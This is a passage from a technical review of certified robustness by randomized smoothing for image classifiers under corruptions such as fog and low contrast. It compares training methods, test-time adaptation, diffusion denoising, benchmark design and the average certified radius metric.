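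| FourierMix, no penalty | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.326 | 0.386 | 0.453 |
| FourierMix + JSD | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.504 |
| FourierMix + HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.521 |

FourierMix with HCR has the best mACR, 27% above the Gaussian baseline. But JSD on plain noisy images alone gives 0.076 of the 0.097 gain. AugMix does not improve on it, because it loses more on other corruptions than it gains on low-frequency ones.

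Sun and colleagues compare FourierMix with the Gaussian baseline and with AugMix, but its nearest competitor on CIFAR-10-C is Gaussian training with JSD. The next table compares FourierMix with that competitor on all three datasets. It combines FourierMix with HCR for CIFAR and with JSD for ImageNet, the better choice in each case.

| Test images | Gaussian | Gaussian + JSD | FourierMix | Share of the gain from JSD alone |
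|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.460 | 78% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.169 | 0.232 | 0.261 | 68% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.256 | 0.395 | 0.399 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10-C, low-frequency group | 0.301 | 0.346 | 0.384 | 54% |
| CIFAR-100-C, low-frequency group | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.199 | 53% |
| ImageNet-C, low-frequency group | 0.155 | 0.220 | 0.242 | 75% |

Augmentation matters more for the low-frequency corruptions, where it accounts for nearly half of the gain on the CIFAR sets. These are also the corruptions where it reduces the relative loss. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian baseline and Gaussian training with JSD both lose 35% of their clean ACR in the low-frequency group, while FourierMix with HCR loses 28% from the same clean ACR as JSD alone. SmoothAdv and MACER, which improve training for clean images, raised the ACR everywhere but did not reduce this loss.

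It is less certain that the even coverage of frequencies is responsible. Sun and colleagues compare FourierMix with FACT, a method that mixes the amplitudes of two different training images and does not control which frequencies it covers. FACT with JSD reached only 0.410 on CIFAR-10-C, which supports their view. However, their tables include no version of FourierMix without the affine copies, so the contribution of the Fourier steps is unknown.

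The ImageNet results suggest that FourierMix helps most against corruptions that resemble the patterns it produces. On the C-bar set it raised the mACR from 0.395, with JSD alone, to 0.413. The entire gain comes from brown noise, where the ACR rose from 0.395 to 0.544, and plasma noise, where it rose from 0.113 to 0.227. Both are low-frequency patterns. FourierMix produces similar ones because it changes frequencies proportionally, so the change is largest at the low frequencies, where photographs have the most power. Averaged over the other eight corruptions, FourierMix is slightly behind JSD alone, at 0.421 against 0.430.

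### What remains after training

On the CIFAR datasets, FourierMix with HCR has closed the gap in the sense that it now does about as well under corruption, on average, as the 2019 Gaussian baseline does on clean images. Its mACR on CIFAR-10-C is 0.460, and the baseline's ACR on clean CIFAR-10 is 0.461. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 0.261 under corruption, above the baseline's 0.238 on clean images.

A gap remains relative to the same classifier's results on clean images, but it has shrunk from 21% to 14% on CIFAR-10, from 29% to 16% on CIFAR-100, and from 57% to 47% on ImageNet. JSD alone reduces the ImageNet gap to 46%.

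FourierMix also raises the 110-layer network's certified accuracy at radius 0.25 under low-frequency corruption on CIFAR-10, from about 45% to 52%. The same classifier reaches 69% on clean images.

Fog and low contrast are still the worst corruptions on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, FourierMix with HCR raised the ACR from 0.187 to 0.275 in fog and from 0.137 to 0.220 under low contrast. On ImageNet, JSD left the ACR in fog at 0.013. AugMix and FourierMix both raised it to 0.041, three times as high but only about 5% of the clean value of 0.751. An ACR of 0.041 means that at most 8% of the foggy images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

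This is unsurprising if much of the damage comes from the image fading while the smoothing noise stays the same. FourierMix's random factors average 1 and vary across frequencies, so they leave overall contrast largely unchanged. Blending with shifted or rotated copies softens fine detail but mostly preserves the broad areas of light and dark. As a result, training includes few strongly faded images.

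These methods do not change the certification procedure. They add computation only during training, where HCR needs six network outputs per image instead of one.

### Why the classifier must stay fixed

A network can also adapt after training, using the images it receives once deployed. This works well for ordinary networks but is difficult to combine with a certificate.

The smoothing theorem assumes that the same base classifier $f$ labels the noisy copies of an image $x$ and those of an attacked image $x+\delta$. If the system adapts its classifier to each input, the attacked image produces a different classifier $f'$, and the theorem does not bound how $f'$ labels the noisy copies.

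A system can avoid this by adapting the classifier to a batch of images, freezing it, and only then issuing certificates. These certificates are valid for the frozen classifier, but they do not protect against an attacker who has tampered with the images used for adaptation, since that attacker could influence $f$ itself.

### Adapting batch normalization

Most image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which subtract a mean from the signals inside the network and divide them by a standard deviation. Both numbers normally come from the training data. Fog changes the signals, so the stored numbers no longer match them. Batch-norm adaptation re-estimates both numbers from unlabelled test images, without changing any trained weights.

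For ordinary networks, this remedy is effective and takes little compute. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports that the remedy lowered the mean corruption error of 25 network architectures, often by about 10 points. Mean corruption error is the error rate on corrupted images relative to that of AlexNet, an early image network. A later method, TENT, also adjusts the scale and offset that each normalization layer learned in training, to make the network's predictions on the test images more confident.

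Sun and colleagues tried batch-norm adaptation and TENT on the Gaussian-trained classifier. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they adapted the network on 500 of the 10,000 corrupted images and then certified it. The mACR fell from 0.363 to 0.356 with batch-norm adaptation and to 0.357 with TENT. Neither method improved the ACR for any of the fifteen corruptions.

They blame the small number of images, which may have biased the classifier towards that sample. This explanation is not very convincing for batch-norm adaptation, because a convolutional layer applies the same normalization at every position in the image. 500 CIFAR images therefore supply about 512,000 values for each mean at full resolution, and tens of thousands even where the network has shrunk the image to 8 by 8.

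### Why another group found large gains

Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarially Robust Classifier with Covariate Shift Adaptation* that the same kind of adaptation greatly improves certified robustness. They also adapt the network before certification and then freeze it. The main difference is the network they start from.

Nandy and colleagues used adversarially trained networks that had never seen Gaussian noise in training. Randomized smoothing works very poorly on such networks without changes. On ImageNet images with noise of standard deviation 0.5, re-estimating the normalization statistics on noisy test images raised the accuracy of a network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks from 0.9% to 47.3%. The same change raised an ordinary network's accuracy only from 0.3% to 7.7%, so adversarial training had made the first network more tolerant of noise, but the wrong statistics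 had hidden this.

The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.5, in per cent, on clean test images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, noise 0.25 | 34.2 | 10.4 |
| Adversarially trained and adapted, noise 0.5 | 46.2 | 43.0 |
| Trained on Gaussian noise, noise 0.5 | 40.4 | 54.4 |

On CIFAR-10 the adapted network beat the noise-trained one. On ImageNet it was well behind at this radius and overtook it only at 1.5.

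In this experiment, adaptation corrects for the smoothing noise but not for fog or blur. The classifier that Sun and colleagues tested had already trained on that noise, so adaptation had much less to correct. Results from Nandy and colleagues for their own noise-trained networks are consistent with this. At the noise level used in training, adaptation lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 59.5% on ImageNet and raised it from 61.2% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10. At 1.5 times that noise level, it raised accuracy from 0.9% to 51.4% on ImageNet and from 25.9% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10.

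Low contrast does not fit this explanation well. Fading a picture makes the smoothing noise relatively stronger, so adaptation should help somewhat, yet Sun and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.137 before batch-norm adaptation and 0.133 after. Nandy and colleagues added smoothing noise to the images they used for adaptation, but Sun and colleagues do not mention doing so. If they left it out, the new statistics would have been wrong for the noisy copies that the network labels during certification.

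Nandy and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, adaptation raised the accuracy of the $\ell_2$-trained network from 31.3% to 50.3%, 8 points below its accuracy on clean images. An ordinary network with the same adaptation reached 49.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, the ordinary network was more accurate after adaptation, at 86.4% against 78.5%.

These results make adversarially trained networks promising candidates for certification in fog, but the radii could still be small, because accuracy can recover while the votes remain divided. The missing experiment would adapt such a network to foggy images with smoothing noise added, freeze it, and certify it on other foggy images.

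Adaptation requires a supply of images taken under the same conditions. Nandy and colleagues argue that weather and equipment seldom change abruptly, so a system will usually receive many such images. This is reasonable for a fixed camera on a foggy morning, but a car that drives in and out of a tunnel would need new statistics more often than it could collect them.

### Denoising before classification

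Another approach leaves the classifier alone and removes the smoothing noise before classification. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced it as a way to certify a network that had never trained on noise. The base classifier becomes a chain of two networks,

$$f(x+\varepsilon) = f_{\text{clf}}\big(\text{denoise}(x+\varepsilon)\big),$$

and since the theorem holds for any $f$, it also holds for the chain. The denoiser can be imperfect without affecting the validity of a certificate. If it does badly, the votes disagree and the radius shrinks.

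The first version needed a custom-trained denoiser and certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, fewer than the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reached without one. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced it with a diffusion model. They used publicly available networks and trained nothing. Each noisy copy goes through the following steps:

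1. Find the stage $t$ of the diffusion process whose noise matches the smoothing noise. At stage $t$ a diffusion model expects $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times the image plus noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$, so the right stage is the one with $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, so that its scale is also what the model expects.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
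4. Label the estimate with an ordinary classifier.

For example, smoothing noise of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.5 on the −1-to-1 scale that diffusion models use, so $\alpha_t = 1/(1+0.5^2) = 0.8$.

Image generators normally run a denoising model hundreds of times, removing a little noise at each step. Carlini and colleagues found that a single run was faster and gave better accuracy. They suggest that the noisy copy already contains all the available information about the original, and that further steps can only destroy some of it because they add new noise.

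The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 standard ImageNet test images for the diffusion method, in per cent, with published results for comparison.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-augmented training | 49.0 | 37.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Best earlier method at each radius | 57.0 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoising | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

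The gain is large at small radii and turns into a deficit at large ones, which need more noise.

Much of the gain may come from the classifier rather than the denoiser. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 76.7% of images at radius 0.25 with a large vision transformer that had also been trained on a much larger set of photographs. With ResNet-110 as the classifier, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* reports only 61.4% for the same method without further training. Cohen and colleagues reached 61% by training on noisy images, without a denoiser. Such a system's performance in fog may therefore depend largely on how well the pretrained classifier performs in fog.

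Testing this takes a lot of computing time. Carlini and colleagues could process 825 noisy CIFAR copies per second on an A100 graphics card, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes about two minutes. Repeating the CIFAR-10-C tests of Sun and colleagues would take about 53 days on one such card.

### The shift that the denoiser introduces

The diffusion model's estimate of the noise is not exact, so a denoised image differs from a clean one. If the true noise is $\sigma\varepsilon$ and the estimate is $\sigma\tilde\varepsilon$, the classifier receives

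$$x + \sigma(\varepsilon-\tilde\varepsilon).$$

The error is proportional to $\sigma$ even if the estimate stays equally good, and in practice the estimate also gets worse as the noise grows. This helps explain why the method loses its lead at large radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* confirmed on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images that the distance between clean and denoised versions increases steadily with the noise.

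One remedy, which Carlini and colleagues had already used on CIFAR-10, is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images. The 2025 work adds a search for difficult cases. It starts from random noise, changes it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and trains the classifier on the result. One step of this search was enough in most of the experiments.

On ImageNet, the off-the-shelf system certified 62% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 68% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74% after fine-tuning on difficult cases. At radius 3, the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 test images, so six percentage points is six images. On CIFAR-10, searching for difficult cases made no difference at radius 0.25, where both kinds of fine-tuning reached 69.6%, but at radius 1 it raised the figure from 42.8% to 46.6%.

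These results are for standard test images. When an image $\hat x$ is corrupted, for example by fog, the classifier receives $\hat x + \sigma(\varepsilon-\tilde\varepsilon)$, which contains both the fog and the denoising error. The error may also be larger than usual, because the diffusion model learned to estimate noise on clear photographs. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised clear photographs prepares it for the denoising error but not for the fog.

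### What denoising could achieve at low contrast

The formula for faded images roughly estimates how a denoising system would perform under pure contrast loss if it ignores contrast. At a quarter of the original contrast and smoothing noise of 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.5 on the faded image requires certifying a radius of 2 on the clean image at noise 1.

Carlini and colleagues' denoising system certified 71% of clean ImageNet images at radius 0.5 with the lowest noise and 29.5% at radius 2 with the highest. Fading the images to a quarter of their contrast should therefore reduce the certified share at radius 0.5 from 71% to about 30%. The same calculation for Gaussian-augmented training gives a fall from 49% to 19%. Denoising would still certify more images, but both systems would lose about 60% of their certificates.

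Unlike noise training, a diffusion model can work at any noise level without retraining, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so an operator could use less smoothing noise when the images are faint. With noise of 0.0625 on the same faded images, the formula predicts that 71% would have a correct label and a radius of at least 0.125. With noise of 0.25, the share could not exceed 60%, which is the system's accuracy on clean images at noise 1. However, with noise of 0.0625, no image could have a radius above about 0.2.

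The operator would have to choose the noise level for a whole period of fog. If the system set it separately for each image, the classifier would again change with its input, and the certificate would no longer hold.

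## Whether the benchmarks and the metric can be trusted

Most of the evidence on certificates for corrupted images uses one metric, the average certified radius (ACR), and two families of test images, the C and C-bar sets. The large losses under corruption appear on both families and in certified accuracy at a fixed radius, so they do not depend on either choice. The gains from better training are less certain. Some depend on which corruptions a benchmark contains, and FourierMix improves certified accuracy at radius 0.25 by only about half as much as it improves the ACR.

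### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

AutoAugment with the JSD penalty for inconsistent predictions beat plain Gaussian training by 10% on both CIFAR-10 benchmarks, but Gaussian training with JSD did even better. The table gives the mean ACR that Sun and colleagues measured over all corruptions.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 C-bar | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100 C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
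| Gaussian | 0.363 | 0.314 | 0.169 | 0.130 |
| Gaussian + JSD | 0.439 | 0.393 | 0.232 | 0.196 |
| AutoAugment + JSD | 0.400 | 0.346 | 0.225 | 0.176 |

AutoAugment trails Gaussian training with JSD by 9% on CIFAR-10-C and 12% on CIFAR-10-C-bar. The gap is 3% on CIFAR-100-C and 10% on CIFAR-100-C-bar, so a developer who tested only on CIFAR-100-C would think the two methods were nearly equal.

AutoAugment's operations include blurring and changes of contrast and brightness, which are also corruptions in the C sets. Researchers often remove such duplicates from the training augmentations, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that removing them may not be enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 networks on one kind of transformation each and tested them on motion blur. Networks trained with geometric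 transformations did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better. None was trained on motion blur, but the training procedure overlaid shifted copies of an image, which can look like blur.

To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took the last hidden layer of an ordinary network as a list of features $\hat f$ and recorded how much a transformation $t$ changes them on average:

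$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Their minimal sample distance is the distance from a corruption's average feature change to the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They use the nearest augmentation because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

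They then compared 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so training with transformations closer to a corruption generally led to fewer errors on it. The correlation was weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Mintun and colleagues built the C-bar sets from the ten of 30 candidate corruptions that lay farthest from the C set. They matched the severities so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on C-bar as on C. If an augmented network makes more errors on C-bar, it is probably because its training resembled the C set. The table gives error rates in per cent for networks without certificates. Patch Gaussian is an augmentation that adds noise in square patches.

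| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 C-bar | ImageNet-C | ImageNet C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over the ordinary ImageNet network shrinks from 9 points to 1. AutoAugment's errors increase least on both datasets, which is some evidence against the claim by Sun and colleagues that AutoAugment overfits to CIFAR-10-C.

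Their evidence for that claim depends heavily on one corruption. Without JSD, AutoAugment scored below the Gaussian baseline on C-bar, but nearly all of the difference comes from ripple, where its ACR was 0.248 and the baseline's was 0.365. On the other nine corruptions, the two methods average 0.310 and 0.309. Ripple was also the only CIFAR-10 C-bar corruption on which Mintun and colleagues found AutoAugment worse than ordinary training, though only by two points. Adding JSD raised the smoothed classifier's ripple score by 62%, far more than any of its other C-bar scores, so the 0.248 may be an error.

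A few corruptions can also make an augmentation appear successful. If ImageNet C-bar left out blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for the ordinary network. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the augmentations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. On this view, a benchmark with fifteen corruptions has only fifteen test examples, and developers need a separate set of dissimilar corruptions that they never use for tuning.

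### Test sets centred on one frequency

The C and C-bar corruptions differ in frequency, size and type all at once, which makes it hard to tell why a classifier fails. Sun and colleagues therefore created CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F, in which every corruption is random noise centred on a chosen frequency. They make each image as follows:

1. Choose a central frequency $f_c$ from 1 to 16, and give the noise at each frequency $f$ the strength
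$$\frac{P(f)}{(|f-f_c|+1)^{\alpha}}\cdot u.$$
Here $P(f)$ is the strength of the clean image at that frequency, clipped to stay within fixed limits, and $u$ is a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. Give every striped pattern a random phase and transform the result into pixels.
3. Scale this noise to an $\ell_2$ size of 8, 10 or 12 and add it to the clean image.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how far the noise spreads to other frequencies. Leaving $P(f)$ aside, noise one step from the centre is 12.5% as strong as at the centre when $\alpha=3$, and 71% as strong when $\alpha=0.5$. Three sizes, four values of $\alpha$ and 16 central frequencies give 192 test sets for each dataset. They can be downloaded from *FourierMix*, the code repository of Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022).

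The stated centre frequency $f_c$ can be misleading when the noise is spread over many frequencies. A photograph's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so without clipping, a set with $f_c=16$ and $\alpha=0.5$ would contain patterns four times as strong at frequency 1 as at frequency 16. Clipping reduces the imbalance, but the sets with $\alpha$ of 2 or 3 are better for judging the effect of a single frequency.

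On those narrower sets, the certified radii dipped at low-to-middle frequencies, as in the heat maps. AutoAugment and AugMix did relatively better against low-frequency noise. On CIFAR-10-F, the curves for AugMix with JSD and Gaussian training with JSD cross at middle frequencies, so the better choice depends on the frequency. FourierMix with its hierarchical penalty, HCR, was not markedly weak in any frequency range. Its ACR was on average 11.8% higher than that of AugMix with HCR on CIFAR-10-F, and 16.0% higher on CIFAR-100-F.

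On the C and C-bar sets, the same lead was only 5% to 8%. FourierMix may do well on the new sets partly because it resembles them, since both change each frequency roughly in proportion to its strength in the photograph. Sun and colleagues argue that FourierMix does not overfit, because the formulas and the visual patterns differ. But different formulas can produce similar effects, as overlaid shifted copies and motion blur do. Measuring the minimal sample distance between FourierMix and the new test sets would show how similar they are.

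The main limitation of these sets is that they contain only synthetic noise added to full-contrast images. They include no blur or fading and, because their frequencies start at 1, no uniform change in brightness. A classifier could therefore do well on all 192 sets and still lose most of its certificates in fog. In their preprint, Sun and colleagues recommend using the sets alongside existing benchmarks, not in place of them. Certifying one model on all 192 sets takes about 17 days, at 500 images per set and 15 seconds per image.

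### Easy images dominate the average

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Chenhao Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using the ACR altogether. Jiachen Sun, who led the study of corrupted images, is a different researcher.

They object to how the radius grows with $p_A$, the share of noisy copies that get the correct label. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about $0.7\sigma$ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. In the extreme case, a small improvement on an easy image adds over 1,000 times as much to the ACR as the same improvement on a hard one. An improvement that leaves $p_A$ below one half adds nothing.

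Suppose two smoothed classifiers with $\sigma=0.25$ each label 100 foggy images. Classifier A gets 40 right, with 99.9% of the votes on each, and classifier B gets 90 right, with 90% of the votes on each.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.309 | 0.288 |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0 | 40% | 90% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | 40% | 90% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 40% | 0% |

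Classifier A has the higher ACR even though it labels fewer than half as many images correctly as B. The two ACRs alone don't show that A is still the better choice for someone who needs a radius of 0.5, while B is better for someone who needs 0.25.

Chenhao Sun and colleagues also prove that a classifier that gives every image the same label can reach any ACR, given enough noisy copies of each image. This worry is theoretical on CIFAR-10, where such a classifier has an ACR of about 0.095 with 100,000 copies at $\sigma=0.25$ and would need more than $10^{75}$ copies to match the Gaussian baseline's 0.461.

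The problem does occur with two equally common classes. Chenhao Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every image, at $\sigma=1$. The constant classifier scores higher with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), lower with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and higher again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909) or any larger number.

Published training methods show the same bias. The table gives results from Chenhao Sun and colleagues on clean CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma=0.25$, with certified accuracy in per cent.

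| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 |
| MACER | 0.529 | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 40.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.544 | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 |
| Gaussian + JSD | 0.547 | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 |
| Easy-image training | 0.564 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 |

Every method with a higher ACR than Gaussian training also classifies fewer images correctly. The contrast is larger at $\sigma=1$, where MACER has an ACR of 0.760 and classifies 39.5% of the images correctly, while Gaussian training has an ACR of 0.534 and classifies 51.5% correctly.

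Chenhao Sun and colleagues designed the method in the last row to show that neglecting hard images is enough to raise the ACR. Partway through training, they discard every image for which the network labels too few noisy copies correctly. They then show the network the remaining images more often if their radius is larger, and replace some of the random noise with equally large noise that is more likely to fool the network. At $\sigma=1$ they discard 42% of the training set, yet their method has the highest ACR of those they compare. At $\sigma=0.25$, however, its lead over the best earlier method is only 0.002, about the same as the variation between training runs.

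Chenhao Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods have still made progress, because they certify many more images at large radii. The critique applies most strongly to ranking methods by the ACR alone. Of ten papers at leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 that customized their networks and claimed a new best result, seven relied on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

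Chenhao Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii or, better, the whole distribution of $p_A$ across the test images. With the distribution, a user can work out the results for fewer noisy copies without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at $\sigma=1$ with only 100 copies and 99% confidence requires a $p_A$ of about 0.81, so the user can look up how many images exceed that value.

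### Corrupted images at a fixed radius

A corruption that reduces $p_A$ from 0.999 to 0.99 on easy images lowers their certified radii by a quarter, although the vote barely changes, so the ACR might exaggerate the harm. Jiachen Sun and colleagues also published certified accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at one radius, 0.25. To check for exaggeration, the table compares the relative changes in ACR and certified accuracy, assuming that both refer to FourierMix with HCR.

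| Comparison | Change in ACR | Change in certified accuracy at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training, clean to corrupted | −21% | −18% |
| Gaussian training, clean to low-frequency | −35% | −32% |
| Gaussian training, clean to high-frequency | −6% | −5% |
| Gaussian to FourierMix, clean images | +16% | +6% |
| Gaussian to FourierMix, corrupted images | +27% | +13% |
| Gaussian to FourierMix, low-frequency corruptions | +28% | +17% |

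The losses are almost the same on both measures, so averaging does not cause them. The benefit of FourierMix is much smaller at the fixed radius, which suggests that much of its ACR gain comes from larger radii on images that already had a useful certificate.

JSD alone accounts for most of the ACR gain on corrupted images, but its real benefit is harder to judge because Jiachen Sun and colleagues do not report certified accuracy for it. In Chenhao Sun and colleagues' results on clean images, JSD raises ACR by 13% but certified accuracy at radius 0.25 by less than one percentage point. If the same holds in bad weather, an operator who needs that radius would gain little from JSD.

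Certification produces a radius for every image, so reporting accuracy at radii of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for each corruption would take no extra computation. The figure at radius 0 would also supply the missing accuracy on corrupted images.

### Sampling error and odd figures

Jiachen Sun and colleagues give no error bars for their results on 500 CIFAR or 350 ImageNet images. The Gaussian-trained classifier's certified accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 imply that its certified radii have a standard deviation of about a third across images, counting wrong predictions as zero. An ACR from 500 images is therefore uncertain by about ±0.03. This hardly matters for fog, which more than halves the ACR, but many differences between training methods are smaller than 0.03.

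On ImageNet-C, FourierMix with JSD leads Gaussian training with JSD by 0.399 to 0.395. The most precise way to test such a gap is a paired comparison, which subtracts one method's radius from the other's on the same image, because easy images tend to be easy for both methods. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.7 for the radii and a correlation of 0.9 between the methods, the gap would be uncertain by about 0.004, as large as the gap itself, if each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity used a different set of 350 images. If all the combinations used the same 350 images, the uncertainty could be as large as 0.03.

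The results for single corruptions also give only weak support for FourierMix. It is ahead on six of the fifteen, behind on eight and level on one, and without frost its average lead would be only 0.0005. The case for FourierMix is much stronger on CIFAR-10-C, where FourierMix with HCR beats Gaussian training with JSD on 13 of the 15 corruptions, by 0.02 on average.

Some published figures are also hard to believe. AutoAugment has a lower ACR on clean images (0.411) than on high-frequency corruptions (0.431). With JSD added, its ACR is still lower on clean CIFAR-10 images (0.432) than on artificially brightened ones (0.483). An unusually hard sample of clean images would explain this only if the other methods were certified on a different sample, because the Gaussian baseline shows no such pattern. If the figures are right, AutoAugment with JSD loses only 7% of its ACR under corruption, the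 smallest loss of any method in the study.

The ImageNet baseline also differs between papers. Jiachen Sun and colleagues report a clean ACR of 0.600 for Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.5$, while Chenhao Sun and colleagues report 0.733 for the same kind of network and noise level. Leaving out the normalization layer may account for part of the difference. JSD improves the weaker baseline by 23% and the stronger one by 12%, so the ImageNet gains from better training may partly reflect a weak baseline.

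### One noise level per dataset

Jiachen Sun and colleagues used a single noise level for each dataset, but both the ranking and the size of the effects can change with the noise level. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Chenhao Sun and colleagues found that JSD's lead over Gaussian training grew from 13% at $\sigma=0.25$ to 42% at $\sigma=1$. The ACR of Gaussian training rose from 0.486 at $\sigma=0.25$ to 0.562 at $\sigma=0.5$, then fell to 0.534 at $\sigma=1$. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* explains such a fall by showing that smoothing shrinks the region of images that belong to a class if the region is bounded or narrow, and that the region disappears with enough noise.

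The loss in ACR under corruption probably depends on the noise level too. If we apply the formula for faded images to these clean results, halving the contrast reduces the ACR of Gaussian training by 42% at $\sigma=0.25$ and 52% at $\sigma=0.5$. Chenhao Sun and colleagues recommend testing several noise levels and reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius. With three levels, this would take about 20 days per training method on CIFAR-10-C.

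### The comparison with uncertified networks

Jiachen Sun and colleagues cited uncertified networks that stay accurate in fog as evidence that the images are not simply too hard. But those networks receive only the foggy image, while the base classifier of a smoothed system receives the foggy image with heavy random noise added. A lorry may be easy to recognise through fog or noise alone, but not through both together.

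Images that combine fog with smoothing noise are especially hard to classify, because fog fades the image and the noise then obscures more of it. The uncertified networks classify foggy images without this added noise, so their accuracy cannot show whether a better smoothed classifier could keep its certificates in fog.

A more informative test would add one sample of smoothing noise to each corrupted image before classifying it. The test should use networks trained on noise combined with varied augmentations, since an ordinary network fails under noise even on uncorrupted images. Their accuracy would estimate the average $p_A$ under each corruption. Running the test on all of CIFAR-10-C takes 750,000 network evaluations, fewer than certifying eight images. If some of these networks stayed accurate on foggy images with added noise, better training could probably recover more of the lost certificates.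 If they all failed, the smoothing noise would be the likely obstacle, and the defender would need less of it or a different kind of certificate.
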